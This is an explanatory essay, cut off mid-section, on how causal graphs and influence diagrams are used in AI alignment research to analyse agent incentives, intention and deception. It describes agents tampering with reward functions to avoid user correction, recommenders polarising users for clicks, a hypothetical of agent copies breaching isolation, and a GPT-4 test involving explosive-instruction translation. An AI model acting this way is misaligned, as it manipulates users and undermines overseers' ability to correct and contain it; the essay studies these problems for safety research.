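# Causal graphs over high-level concepts in AI alignment: what they assume about the systems they describe

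## Causal graphs and the variables they take as given

A causal model describes mathematically which parts of a system depend on which others, so that someone can work out what would happen if one part changed. The approach goes back to the American biologist and statistician Sewall Wright in the 1920s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) names two later books as especially influential, one by Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines and one by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Epidemiologists, econometricians and philosophers have added to the field since.

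Researchers in AI alignment have also taken up causal models, because they see many of the concepts they worry about as causal. Everitt, Hammond and colleagues, who write for the Causal Incentives Working Group, make this case in the opening post of their series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*. On their account, an agent is a system whose goals cause its behaviour, intention concerns the causes of an action, and whether someone deceived you depends partly on what influenced your beliefs. If they are right, a good causal model of an AI system could settle questions about intent or deception that otherwise stay vague.

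A causal graph has to start from a list of variables. An epidemiologist can usually use variables that clinics already measure, but nobody has a comparable list for the inside of a trained neural network.

### Functions, graphs and interventions

A structural causal model has four parts, which Yang and Bareinboim (2025), in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, write as ⟨U, V, F, P(U)⟩. U is a set of background or noise variables, whose values come from outside the model. V is the set of variables that the model is about. F contains one function for each variable in V:

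v_i ← f_i(pa_i, u_i)

Here pa_i is the values of the variable's direct causes (its "parents") and u_i is its noise. The arrow means assignment, as in a computer program, so the right side determines the left side and not the reverse. P(U) is a probability distribution over the noise. Drawing values for U and evaluating the functions in order gives every variable in V a value.

The graph summarizes the model. It has a node for each variable in V and an arrow from X to Y whenever X is an argument in the function for Y. A two-headed arrow joins two variables that share a source of noise. The Stanford entry uses a gas grill as its example, with equations such as Flame = Gas level × Igniter and Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on. Its graph has an arrow from the igniter to the flame and none from the meat to the flame. The graph omits the form of the functions, including the multiplication, so many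 different models share one graph. The graph also depends on which variables are listed. Gas knob is an indirect cause of Flame through Gas level, but becomes a direct cause if Gas level is removed from the list.

To intervene on a variable is to replace its function and leave the other functions unchanged. The simplest intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function with a constant. Suppose the knob is on high and a cook forces the flame to low. Replacing the equation for Flame with Flame = 1 and solving the system again gives rare meat, but the gas level stays high because the flame does not affect it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains that, for Pearl and others who work with interventions, an intervention is any suitably external causal process and has no essential connection with human action.

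### Seeing and setting give different answers

Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, describe a clinic with two treatments for a chronic disease. The noise variable U is the patient's age, rescaled to be uniformly distributed from 0 to 1. Physicians prescribe treatment 0 to the oldest patients, those with U of 0.8 or more, and treatment 1 to everybody else. An adjustable parameter sets how much worse treatment 1 is. When it is 0.1, a patient on treatment 0 recovers if U is below 0.4, while a patient on treatment 1 recovers only if U is below 0.3. So treatment 0 helps some patients whom treatment 1 would not, and it is worse for nobody.

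In the clinic's records, no patient on treatment 0 recovered, since all of them are above 0.8. Of the patients on treatment 1, 37.5 per cent (0.3/0.8) recovered. An analyst who compares the two groups using only these records will recommend treatment 1.

The model supports the opposite choice of treatment. Under do(X = 0), every patient gets treatment 0 regardless of age, and 40 per cent recover, compared with 30 per cent under do(X = 1). Age influenced both the prescription and the recovery, and the intervention removes its influence on the prescription.

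That calculation replaced the physicians' rule for prescribing but kept the rule for recovery, which the modularity assumption permits. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, states that under this assumption, intervening on any set of variables S leaves p(x_i | pa_i), the distribution of a variable given its direct causes, unchanged for every variable outside S. If a fivefold rise in demand for treatment 0 led the pharmacy to dilute it, the rule for recovery would change too, and the 40 per cent would be wrong. The assumption could also fail in the grill example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that one might set the flame by pouring in kerosene and lighting it, which works as an intervention on the flame provided that no kerosene gets into the meat, a condition that cannot be checked from the model alone.

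### Three levels of causal claims

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, all of which arise in the clinic example. Association concerns what we learn from observing, such as how often patients on treatment 1 recover, and is written P(y | x). Intervention concerns what happens when we act, and is written P(y | do(x)). Counterfactuals concern what would have happened in a particular case had things gone differently.

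If a patient received treatment 1 and did not recover, we can ask whether treatment 0 would have worked. From what happened, we can infer that the noise U lies between 0.3 and 0.8. Treatment 0 would have worked if U was between 0.3 and 0.4, which is a fifth of that range, so the probability that it would have worked is 20 per cent. This number appears neither in the clinic's records nor in the results of a trial on the whole population. We always answer such questions by using what happened to narrow down the noise, replacing the function, and computing again with the narrowed noise.

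Data from a lower level are not, in general, enough to answer questions at a higher one. Yang and Bareinboim cite a theorem showing this and summarise it with the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's motto "no causes in, no causes out". A million more records from the clinic would not make the ranking of the two treatments any less misleading. Correcting it takes a randomised trial or assumptions of the kind that a causal graph encodes. Someone with the complete structural causal model could calculate the answers at all three levels, but Yang and Bareinboim add that people rarely know a real system in such detail.

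### A neural network is the rare case

People know a trained neural network in enough detail to write it out as a causal model. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) do this in *Causal Abstraction*, with a variable for each neuron. Each neuron's function multiplies the previous layer's activations by the trained weights, adds them up and applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum. The inputs come from outside the network. The causal model needs no noise term, although when a language model draws its next word at random, the draw can be treated as one.

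Interventions are equally easy. A researcher can stop the computation halfway, overwrite one activation and let the rest run. Modularity holds by construction, because overwriting an activation doesn't change the weights that produce the others. Geiger and colleagues contrast this with weather, brains and economies, whose small parts nobody can measure or set so precisely, and write that in an obvious sense "we already know all the low-level causal facts about a deep learning model". Alignment researchers therefore already have a network's low-level causal structure when they ask whether it is deceiving its user, so whatever they still lack must be something else.

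What they lack is a way up. The low-level variables are activations, millions of them in a large model, and the question was about deception. A tiny network from the same paper shows that the step can go wrong even when there is almost nothing to summarise. It takes two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂, and has three hidden neurons:

h₁ = x₁ − x₂ if that is positive, otherwise 0
h₂ = x₂ − x₁ if that is positive, otherwise 0
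h₃ = x₁ + x₂

The output is half the sum of the three hidden values, and it always equals the larger of the two inputs. For inputs 7 and 1, the hidden values are 6, 0 and 8, so the output is 7.

Geiger and colleagues use this network to illustrate how to simplify a causal model in stages. They drop h₃, merge h₁ and h₂, and end with a single yes-or-no variable for whether x₁ is at least as large as x₂. The simplified model returns x₁ if it is and x₂ otherwise. Most people would write down this procedure if asked how to find a maximum, and it gives the same output as the network on every input.

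The simplified model no longer matches the network once someone sets the hidden neurons by hand. If the inputs stay at 7 and 1 but h₁ and h₂ are set to 0 and 6, the values they would have with the inputs swapped, the yes-or-no variable flips to "no" and the simplified model returns 1. The network still returns 7, which is half of 0 + 6 + 8, because its output depends on h₁ and h₂ only through their sum. On any ordinary run, that sum is the gap between the two inputs. A model that has a variable "gap" and returns half of gap + x₁ + x₂ matches the network whatever values one forces on h₁ and h₂.

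Both descriptions are in plain human terms and match the network perfectly as long as it runs undisturbed, but one of them includes a variable whose value makes no difference to the output. With three neurons, a page of arithmetic is enough to discover this. "Honesty" in a large language model can't be checked that way. A researcher who finds a pattern of activations that goes along with honest answers has not yet shown that the pattern affects those answers, because the yes-or-no variable also matched the undisturbed network without affecting its output.

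Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) note in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* that most work in causality "starts from the premise that the causal variables are given", so the field gives little help in choosing them. They had images in mind, where the data are pixels and the variables of interest are objects, but the same problem arises with a network's activations. In interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the low-level causal model as the network itself and the high-level model as a hypothesis that researchers propose about the algorithm the network implements.

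### What the modeller has to supply

A causal model needs four ingredients before anyone can calculate with it, and people understand where to get some of them much better than others.

Schölkopf and colleagues point out that much prior knowledge is implicit in the choice of what to measure, and that the right level of detail depends on the task and on which interventions are possible. Even after a variable has been named, the same name can refer to different variables. In the comments on *Causality: A Brief Introduction*, by Hammond, Everitt, Richens and colleagues, one reader imagines a sprinkler that a sensor should turn on when there is a violet cube on the lawn. The owner puts out a cube that someone has painted in a fine mix of red and blue. It looks violet to the owner but doesn't register as violet on the sensor, so the sprinkler stays off and the grass dies. The reply was that the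 owner and the sensor had different measurement procedures, and so were measuring different random variables.

The arrows are the best understood of the four. Observational data usually narrow the graph down only to a class of candidates. For example, if X and Z are correlated but become independent once Y is known, three graphs fit equally well: the chain X → Y → Z, its reverse, and a graph in which Y causes both. Experiments can decide between them. The Stanford entry reports that if there are no hidden common causes, interventions always suffice to find the whole graph, though one may have to intervene separately on all variables but one. In a neural network, one can read the low-level arrows off the wiring. All these methods take the variables as given.

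Using a causal graph requires choosing which interventions to permit. On paper, any variable can be set to any value, but real systems don't always allow this. Regular cash payments to people on parole raise their income without fixing it, since savings, family and work still affect it. An intervention can also be ambiguous. The standard example is total cholesterol, which is a sum of components with different effects on the heart, so "set it to this value" may not describe a single action. In the small network above, with inputs 7 and 1, one can force both h₁ and h₂ to zero, and the output is then 4, although those inputs never produce that combination on their own. The modeller must decide whether a high-level model has to give the right output in such cases, and a stricter requirement rules out more models.

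*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) distinguishes interventions, which belong to a mathematical model, from actions, which people take in the world. It argues that a model therefore makes no testable predictions until someone specifies which actions count as which interventions, a rule it calls an interpretation. When the system is a neural network, the link between model and system also needs an abstraction map, which *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) defines as a function from the network's hidden states to the states of a proposed algorithm. Modellers often leave the link unstated. The philosopher Jenn McDonald opens a paper on what makes a causal model apt with Gallow's complaint that people have done relatively little to clarify what endorsing such a model commits them to.

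The exchange about the violet cube ended in near agreement. A commenter writing as one of the Working Group granted that causality "doesn't solve the reference problem in general", but added that it does no worse here than ordinary language, which is why the group mostly uses it to talk precisely about AI systems. This seems a fair defence of causality as a vocabulary, but it is less reassuring when that vocabulary is used to support a conclusion about safety. For example, someone might draw a causal influence diagram, a graph that marks an agent's decisions and utilities, and prove from it that a system has no incentive to change its user's opinions. The proof is about a node labelled "user opinion". Whether it also applies to the system depends on what justifies the modeller in using that variable and what connects the variable to the running machine.

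## Reading an agent's incentives from a causal influence diagram

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph that also marks what an agent chooses and what it is trying to achieve. Decision nodes, drawn as squares, represent the agent's choices. Utility nodes, drawn as diamonds, hold the numbers whose expected sum the agent maximises. All other variables are chance nodes, drawn as circles. Decision analysts had long used influence diagrams to help people make better decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead uses them to predict how a machine learning system will behave if training makes it good at its objective.

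An arrow into a chance or utility node means causal influence, as in any causal graph. An arrow into a decision node, called an information link, means that the agent knows the value of the variable at the arrow's tail when it chooses. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a program that recommends how many calories a user should eat, with the user's fitness as its utility. Physical activity affects the user's fitness and the step count on a fitness tracker. The program receives only the step count, so the diagram has an information link from the step count to the recommendation and none from physical activity.

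The model behind the diagram is a structural causal model in which every variable except the decision has a function. The agent supplies the missing function by choosing a policy, a rule that takes the observed values and returns a choice. The result is an ordinary structural causal model, in which one can intervene and ask counterfactual questions. An optimal policy maximizes the expected sum of the utilities.

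Someone who draws a diagram usually doesn't know the functions, so the results are about what the arrows alone allow. A diagram "admits" an incentive if at least one choice of functions and noise that fits the arrows produces that incentive. A graphical criterion for an incentive is sound if, whenever a diagram doesn't meet it, no model that fits the diagram has the incentive. It is complete if, whenever a diagram meets it, at least one such model does. Completeness means that nobody can sharpen the criterion without knowing more than the arrows, but a particular system whose diagram meets the criterion may still lack the incentive.

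### Four incentives

Everitt and colleagues prove sound and complete criteria for four incentives, all for diagrams with a single decision.

A variable has value of information if the agent could reach a higher expected utility by observing it before deciding. We test for this by adding an information link from the variable to the decision, then checking whether the agent could still learn anything from the variable about a utility that the decision affects, given the decision and everything else the agent observes. We can check this on the graph using a criterion called d-separation. Information passes along a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C) unless we already know the middle variable. It passes through a collision (A → B ← C) only if we know the middle variable or something downstream of it. If the calorie program also received an estimate of walking distance, calculated from the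 step count alone, that estimate would have no value of information, because its only route to fitness runs back through the step count, which the program already knows. Physical activity does have value of information, even though the program can't observe it.

A variable has a response incentive if, under every optimal policy, some intervention on the variable would change the decision. To test whether a diagram admits one, delete the information links from observations that have no value, then look for a directed path from the variable to the decision. Everitt and colleagues apply this test to a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades from their gender and high school. By assumption, race affects which school a student attended, the school affects the student's education and therefore the grade, and gender affects neither. The test deletes the link from gender, but the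 path from race through high school to the prediction remains. The diagram therefore admits a response incentive on race, even though the university never gave the model anyone's race. When the incentive is present, every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair, because changing an applicant's race would sometimes change the prediction. Withholding the high school from the model removes the path. A response incentive can also be desirable, for example on a shutdown button.

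Race has no value of information in this example, because it doesn't help to predict the grade once the school is known. An analyst who checked only for value of information would have missed the problem.

A variable has value of control if the agent could attain more utility were it allowed to choose that variable's function. To test for this, one deletes the same useless information links and looks for a directed path from the variable to a utility node. A variable can have value of control even if the agent has no way to control it.

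The instrumental control incentive adds that condition. Write U for total utility, pa for what the agent observes, and X_d for the value that X would take if the decision were d. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy,

E[U with X set to X_d | pa] ≠ E[U | pa]

for some alternative decision d. The left side describes an odd hypothetical. The agent acts as it normally would, but X behaves as though the agent had chosen d. If utility changes, then part of what the agent achieves, it achieves through X. The criterion is simply a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through X.

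The proofs for this criterion are short. If there is no such path, either the decision can't change X or X can't change the utility, so the two sides of the formula are equal. If there is a path, let every variable on it copy the one before it and set all the others to zero. Utility then equals the decision, so the best choice is 1, and setting X to the value it would have had under a decision of 0 lowers the utility to 0. This second half proves completeness using one model built for the purpose, so completeness means only that the graph allows an incentive. Ryan Carey, who co-wrote the paper, later wrote that nobody has established how often an incentive is present when the graph allows one.

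### The recommender

The diagram for a content recommender begins with the user's original opinions, which affect a model of those opinions. The system observes this model when it decides which posts to show, so an information link runs from the model to that decision. The posts affect the user's later opinions, which the diagram calls "influenced user opinions". Clicks are the utility, and they depend on the posts and the influenced opinions.

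Every node except the decision has value of control here, including the original opinions, which the system cannot change. Only the influenced user opinions and the clicks themselves lie on a directed path from the decision to the utility. The diagram therefore admits an instrumental control incentive on the influenced opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest that emotional users may be easier to predict, so a system could raise its click rate by first showing posts that stir up strong emotions.

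A pair of equations from Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, puts numbers on this if we read them as posts and opinions. Let D be 1 if the system shows polarising posts and 0 if it shows calm ones, let O be 1 if the user becomes polarised, and let U be the number of clicks:

O = D
U = O + D

The best choice is to show polarising posts (D = 1), which yields two clicks. If the system showed those posts but the user had the opinions that calm posts would have produced, O would be 0 and the system would get one click. The system therefore gains one click through its effect on the user's opinions.

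Everitt and colleagues remove the incentive by changing the objective. Their redesigned system is rewarded for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original preferences. The posts still change the user's opinions, but an arrow no longer runs from those opinions to the utility. Because the graphical criterion is sound, no choice of functions that fits the new diagram can bring the incentive back. The system still has an incentive to obtain predicted clicks, so it still looks for posts that the user will like.

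The redesign works only if the predictor correctly predicts what the original user would click. Ordinary browsing data already reflects the effect of earlier posts on the people who clicked, so training the predictor on it restores the missing arrow. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it to predict the clicks each post would have received if the system had offered that post alone. Carey's later version replaces predicted clicks with the clicks the user would give after seeing inert posts, which don't change preferences. No one can observe these clicks, because real users have seen real posts, and Carey notes that inferring them from gradual shifts in behaviour requires further assumptions.

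### Objectives that leave out a path

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) turn this redesign into a general method. They call part of an environment "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to damage on purpose. Their example is a person's political beliefs, since few designers would want to write down which beliefs a system should encourage. Their method leaves the beliefs out of the reward and removes whatever the agent could gain by changing them.

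The designer divides the environment's state into a delicate part Z and the rest, and picks a default action. For each action the agent might take, the designer estimates what Z would have been under the default action, and scores the real action as though Z had taken those values. Effects that reach the reward by other routes count as usual. The agent trains on this score, so it optimises in a diagram without arrows from its actions to Z, where, according to the criterion, it has no instrumental control incentive on Z. The designer can estimate Z's values under the default action by simulating a trusted policy, by assuming a rule for how Z tends to change, or by freezing Z at its current value.

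Farquhar and colleagues first test a small game in which an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push that person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. An agent with a path-specific objective scores every action as though the person were still on the path, so it assigns no value to the short path and takes the long one. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the same agent takes the short path, so it responds to the person's position but has no incentive to change it. When the researchers made this agent act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short path.

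Their second test used a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. By assumption, users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Preferences drifted even when the recommendations were completely random. In this environment, accurate recommendations change users' preferences whether or not the system gains from it.

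For this reason Farquhar and colleagues add a third condition, that the delicate part must be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They consider stability hard to prove, and note that earlier methods relied on it without saying so. The worry applies to real recommenders too, since the content that best matches a user's current views might also radicalise them. Carey defines a separate "impact incentive" to cover such side effects. A diagram admits this incentive for a variable whenever both the variable and some utility are downstream of the decision, so the redesigned recommender still admits one for the user's opinions.

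### Tampering with the reward

The reward can also be a delicate part of the environment. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to take actions that bring it reward, and a program on some computer calculates that reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses diagrams to study when an agent would gain from interfering with the program. The reward function at each time step has its own node. A path then runs from the agent's first action through the next reward function to the next reward, alongside the intended path through the state of the world.

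The running example is a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two numbers, each +1 or −1, set the reward for a rock and for a diamond, and each flips when the agent steps on its tile. The user wants diamonds, but the program starts out rewarding rocks by mistake. The user corrects it if the agent walks past. An optimal ordinary agent sets both numbers to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds.

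One remedy is to have the agent evaluate its plans with its current reward function, even if that function later changes. This removes the arrow from future reward functions to the rewards the agent is optimising. But a longer path may remain, because the future reward function will determine the agent's future actions, which affect the outcomes it cares about now. An agent that takes this into account when planning has a reason to protect its current reward function. On the grid, it avoids the user and gathers rocks. If the agent instead plans as though it will always act on its current reward function, the longer path disappears too. That agent neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles, and it gathers diamonds.

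A different remedy is to have the agent treat the user's feedback as evidence about a fixed but unknown intended reward. Under similar assumptions, the only remaining incentive is to make the feedback more informative. Everitt and colleagues point out that this incentive could still lead to harm, for example if the agent forcefully interrogated the user.

All of these results depend on the absence of certain arrows from the diagram. The guarantee for the agent that gathers diamonds assumes, among other things, that the reward function has no direct effect on the rest of the world. If other parties can read the reward function, the agent might gain by changing it to look cooperative. Everitt and colleagues say such assumptions would be easy to miss without careful causal modelling, which is a point in favour of the diagrams. They also observe that no one can identify reward-function tampering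 in the standard formalism for reinforcement learning, because what counts as tampering depends on which part of the environment we interpret as the reward function. In the grid, for example, the tiles count as a reward function because the modeller labelled them that way.

### The same system drawn differently

The verdict on the recommender also depends on how we draw it. Take the equations O = D and U = O + D and substitute the first into the second:

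O = D
U = 2 × D

Posts, opinions and clicks have the same joint distribution as before under every policy. But there is no longer an arrow from opinions to clicks, so there is no longer an instrumental control incentive on opinions. Carey uses this pair to show that a diagram must contain the true causal arrows, not just match the data under every policy. An analyst could tell the two versions apart by changing a user's opinions while holding the posts fixed, but not by trying different recommendation policies.

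We can also delete the opinion node, which leaves an arrow from posts to clicks and the equation U = 2 × D. This diagram is correct, in that anyone who intervenes on the posts will see exactly the clicks it predicts. However, the only incentive it shows is the one to obtain clicks, so a reader who checks every node won't see that the extra click still comes from polarising the user. Designers who worry about opinions will include a node for them, but the diagram won't reveal a variable that nobody thought of, such as the user's mood.

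Merging variables produces the opposite error. Suppose the posts affect a user's political views, X₁, but those views have no effect on clicks. Clicks depend on whether the posts match the user's taste in sport, X₂, which the posts don't change. The arrows are:

D → X₁
X₂ → U
D → U

No directed path runs from the decision D to the utility U through the user's politics or taste in sport, so the system has no instrumental control incentive on either. If a modeller combines the two into a single node, "user opinions", the decision affects that node because it affects politics, and the node affects clicks because it includes taste in sport. The diagram then contains the path D → user opinions → U, so it admits an incentive that the finer diagram rules out.

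Omitting a node is a more serious error for safety than merging nodes, because it can hide a real incentive. Merging can create paths but cannot remove them, so if the coarse diagram shows no path through "user opinions", a correct finer diagram will show none through its parts. Merging can still cause a false alarm, and a designer who responds by cutting the arrow from "user opinions" to clicks also cuts out the taste in sport, which the recommender needs in order to be useful. Merging can also create a cycle, which these diagrams do not allow, so modellers need formal conditions for when merging is safe.

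Carey gives a case in which the choice of nodes decides what counts as the agent. In Q-learning, a system learns to estimate the reward to expect from each action in each state, then takes the action with the highest estimate. If we draw the whole learner as one agent that maximises reward, the future state of the world lies on the path from its action to the reward, so the diagram admits an incentive to control that state. If we instead treat only the component that picks the highest estimate as the agent, its utility is that estimate, which depends on the present state and the action. The future state becomes a side effect and the incentive disappears. Both diagrams describe the same physical system, and Carey notes that any harmful influence on the future may be just as finely tuned to the objective even when the diagram shows no such incentive. Experiments that detect agents might settle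 where to draw the boundary, though Carey thinks they depend on modelling choices of their own.

### Whether the design supplies the arrows

*Agent Incentives* lists three limits of the method. The modeller has to know the causal relationships. The diagrams show whether an incentive is possible but not how strong it is. They are also poorly suited to causal relationships that change over time. On the first limit, the paper argues that designing an agent and setting its objective often settles which variables affect which, so the modeller has less to find out.

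For the recommender, this is true of the arrows into the utility node, because the company wrote the code that turns clicks into reward and can edit it to use predicted clicks instead. It is not true of the arrow from posts to opinions, which is a claim about people, but the designer doesn't need to be sure about that arrow because cutting the path at the other end is enough. So the reply works well when the designer wrote at least one link in every dangerous path.

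A trained language model that acts as an agent, running code and using software tools on its own, fits this description less well. Its designers know what text reaches the model and which tools it can call, but what those tools can affect depends on every system they connect to. Suppose a developer tests many copies of such an agent, each meant to be cut off from the others and from the internet, but the copies still exchange messages and reach another company's computers. A diagram drawn from the intended design would have no arrows from one agent's actions to the other agents or to that company, so it would rule out any instrumental control incentive on either.

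The method's guarantees depend on which arrows are missing from the diagram, so wrongly omitting an arrow can invalidate them. The modeller can avoid this error by drawing every arrow they can't exclude. But if the agent has wide access to computers, the resulting diagram has paths from its decision to almost everything, and the modeller can rule out few incentives.

The utility node is also hard to identify for a language model. It represents whatever the agent optimises, which for a simple reinforcement learner is the reward in the code. The reward-tampering analysis covers only this specified objective, not whether a trained model comes to pursue some other goal. That question is a large part of what people want to know about a language model. Its developers know how they calculated the rewards in training, but they cannot infer from this which utility node describes the finished model,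 or whether any does.

Carey notes that only a handful of later works have applied the incentive concepts in experiments. The criteria suit cases where experts know which variables affect which, but not by how much. Experts who know less than this can't draw the diagram, and those with enough experimental data might be able to measure the property of interest directly. Carey recommends that future work start from particular safety problems and use incentive concepts where they help.

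### Models that repeat over time

In *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, Benthall and Lujan (2026) extend these models to agents that act over many periods. They are interested in the economics of computing systems, where many components exchange and store data. They begin with a version of the influence model in which some variables are open, meaning they have neither a function nor a probability distribution. One model can connect to another through these open variables. For example, a model of how much a household spends can join a model of how it invests, with savings and rate of return as the shared variables.

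A structural causal decision process repeats such a model over successive periods. A mapping specifies which values at the end of one period become the open variables of the next. One variable is the discount factor, which sets how much the future counts and can change from period to period.

The most useful addition for modelling AI agents is memory. Analyses of decisions under partial information usually assume that the agent combines all its past observations into the best possible estimate of what it cannot see. Benthall and Lujan make memory a variable like any other, so the modeller has to state what the agent retains. In one of their examples, an agent sees its total resources but not how much of its income is permanent. It chooses a number r that sets how noisy its memory will be, and loses 1/r in utility, so a more accurate memory means a larger loss. The agent makes three decisions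 with different information: what to record, how much to spend and how well to remember. An incentive analysis of an agent that keeps notes between tasks would need to model memory in a similar way.

The framework only partly handles structure that changes. Values, memories and discount rates vary over time, but the same variables and arrows recur in every period. If an agent might open a new channel to the outside world in its fiftieth period, the modeller has to think of that channel in advance and include an arrow for it from the start, with a function that keeps it inactive until then. The framework also covers only a single agent so far.

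## Graphs whose nodes are intentions, beliefs and motives

An incentive analysis shows what an agent could gain by influencing a variable. To decide whether a system deceived somebody, we also need to know why it acted and what it believed. Francis Rhys Ward, working with Tom Everitt and others, has tried to define intention and belief on the same kind of diagram, so that people can calculate or test whether a system intended an outcome.

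### Intention as a reason for acting

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines the intention with which an agent acts. An agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would have been just as good for it, had that action been certain to bring about the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to collect the insurance money, because he would have no reason to light the fire if the money were coming anyway. He would still want to light it if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car, even though he knew that the fire would do so.

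An agent can also act for several reasons, none of which is enough alone. Alice donates to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and she would keep the money if she got only one of these. She intends all three outcomes, but not the newsletter the charity signs her up for. The formal definition handles such cases by using sets of outcomes. It also ties intentions to particular settings of the noise variables.

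Suppose the agent follows policy π. The analyst lists other policies that it could have followed. The agent intentionally causes the values of a set of variables Y in a set of settings w if, for at least one alternative policy π′,

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y held in w at the values π would give it]

and no smaller choice of variables or settings satisfies the inequality. The requirement of a smallest choice keeps the newsletter out.

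We can apply this to their recommender. Half of its users prefer comedy and half prefer drama, and the system has access to each user's preference. It can show comedy, drama or something addictive. Users watch anything addictive and anything that matches their preference, and the system scores 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise. Suppose it always shows addictive content, which scores 1. Showing comedy to everybody would score only 0.5 on average, because the drama lovers wouldn't watch. If the drama lovers were certain to watch, comedy for everybody would also score 1, so the system intends to make the drama lovers watch. Comparing its policy with drama for everybody shows that it also intends to make the comedy lovers watch.

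Suppose some users fall asleep with the app running, which counts as watching. Under this definition, the system doesn't intend this, because it would have happened under every policy. An earlier definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, on which this one builds, wrongly gives the opposite result. Under their definition, an agent that means to influence a variable intends the best possible outcome of that variable. If a sleeping user is worth the most to the system, it intends to make users watch only when they fall asleep, which it cannot bring about.

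The verdict on intention depends on which alternative policies the analyst lists. A policy of matching each user's preference also earns 1, so it does as well as the addictive policy without holding anything fixed. If it is the only alternative listed, the system no longer counts as intending anybody to watch.

Whether the system counts as intending an outcome also depends on which nodes the graph includes. This graph has no node for addiction, so we can't use it to determine whether the system intends to addict users. Suppose we add a node for whether the user is hooked. Addictive content hooks the user, and a hooked user watches everything. If the drama lovers were already hooked, showing comedy to everybody would earn 1, so the system would count as intending to hook them.

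Ward and colleagues usually take the graph to represent the agent's view of the world. They borrow a case from philosophy in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, gets so nervous that he loses control of the car, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. Louis believes the pedestrian and his uncle are two different people, and he doesn't intend to kill the pedestrian. An analyst who used an accurate graph, with one node for the man's death, would conclude that Louis did intend to kill the pedestrian. The definition of intention must therefore use the agent's variables, which may differ from the analyst's.

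### Reading intentions from behaviour

Because an AI system's model of the world is hard to examine, Ward and colleagues give a second definition of intention that uses neither beliefs nor utilities. They treat the system as a "policy oracle", a function that maps each possible intervention on the environment to the policy the system would then follow. The system behaviourally intends an outcome if fixing that outcome changes its policy.

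The two definitions provably agree under two conditions. The system must act optimally for some utility function under every intervention, and it must abandon a policy as soon as the policy has no strict advantage over the alternative. The recommender could break the second condition by continuing to show addictive content once users are certain to watch, since it loses nothing by doing so. An observer would then see no change in behaviour and wrongly infer that the recommender never intended users to watch.

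Ward and colleagues' first application uses published results on CoinRun, a video game in which an agent should collect a coin. During ordinary training, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. An agent trained this way keeps running to the end even when researchers place the coin directly in front of it. Handing it the coin doesn't change its policy, so getting the coin was not its intention, or at least not a sufficient reason for running to the end. An agent trained with coins in many places stops heading for the end when the coin is in front of it, so it intended to get the coin. In theory, one should repeat this test for every minimal set of outcomes that includes the coin, but Ward and colleagues call that infeasible in practice.

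To test language models, Ward and colleagues gave GPT-4 a prompt, edited the prompt so that some outcome was already assured, and judged whether the meaning of the reply changed. In one test, a user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call the emergency services and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended an aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to seek medical attention.

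In another test, GPT-4 was instructed to make the user say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user had already mentioned a banana, but kept hinting when the user had mentioned an apple. When the instructions added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 worked towards "monkey" first and then "banana", as the definition predicts for an instrumental goal. Ward and colleagues print a single exchange for each variation and report no success rates, so the tests demonstrate the method but don't measure how reliably GPT-4 behaves this way.

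In one test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 when a user asked it to, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". GPT-4 changed its behaviour once the outcome was assured, so under the behavioural definition it had intended the user to learn how to make C-4. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised that the instructions were about C-4 until the user mentioned it, in which case it resembles Louis and did not intend that outcome. Or it may have recognised them all along, and the added sentence shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless, in which case the verdict may be correct. The exchange doesn't settle which explanation is right, because the added sentence both assured the outcome and mentioned C-4.

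### Belief and deception in a war game

*Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) starts from a philosophical account in which deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to have a false belief that the deceiver does not hold. The paper uses a structural causal game, which is a causal influence diagram in which each decision and utility belongs to one of several agents.

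An agent believes a proposition, on their definition, if it acts as though it knew the proposition to be true and would have acted differently had it known the proposition to be false. Agent S then deceives agent T about a proposition if:

- S intends to bring about T's decision;
- T believes the proposition, and it is false;
- S does not believe it.

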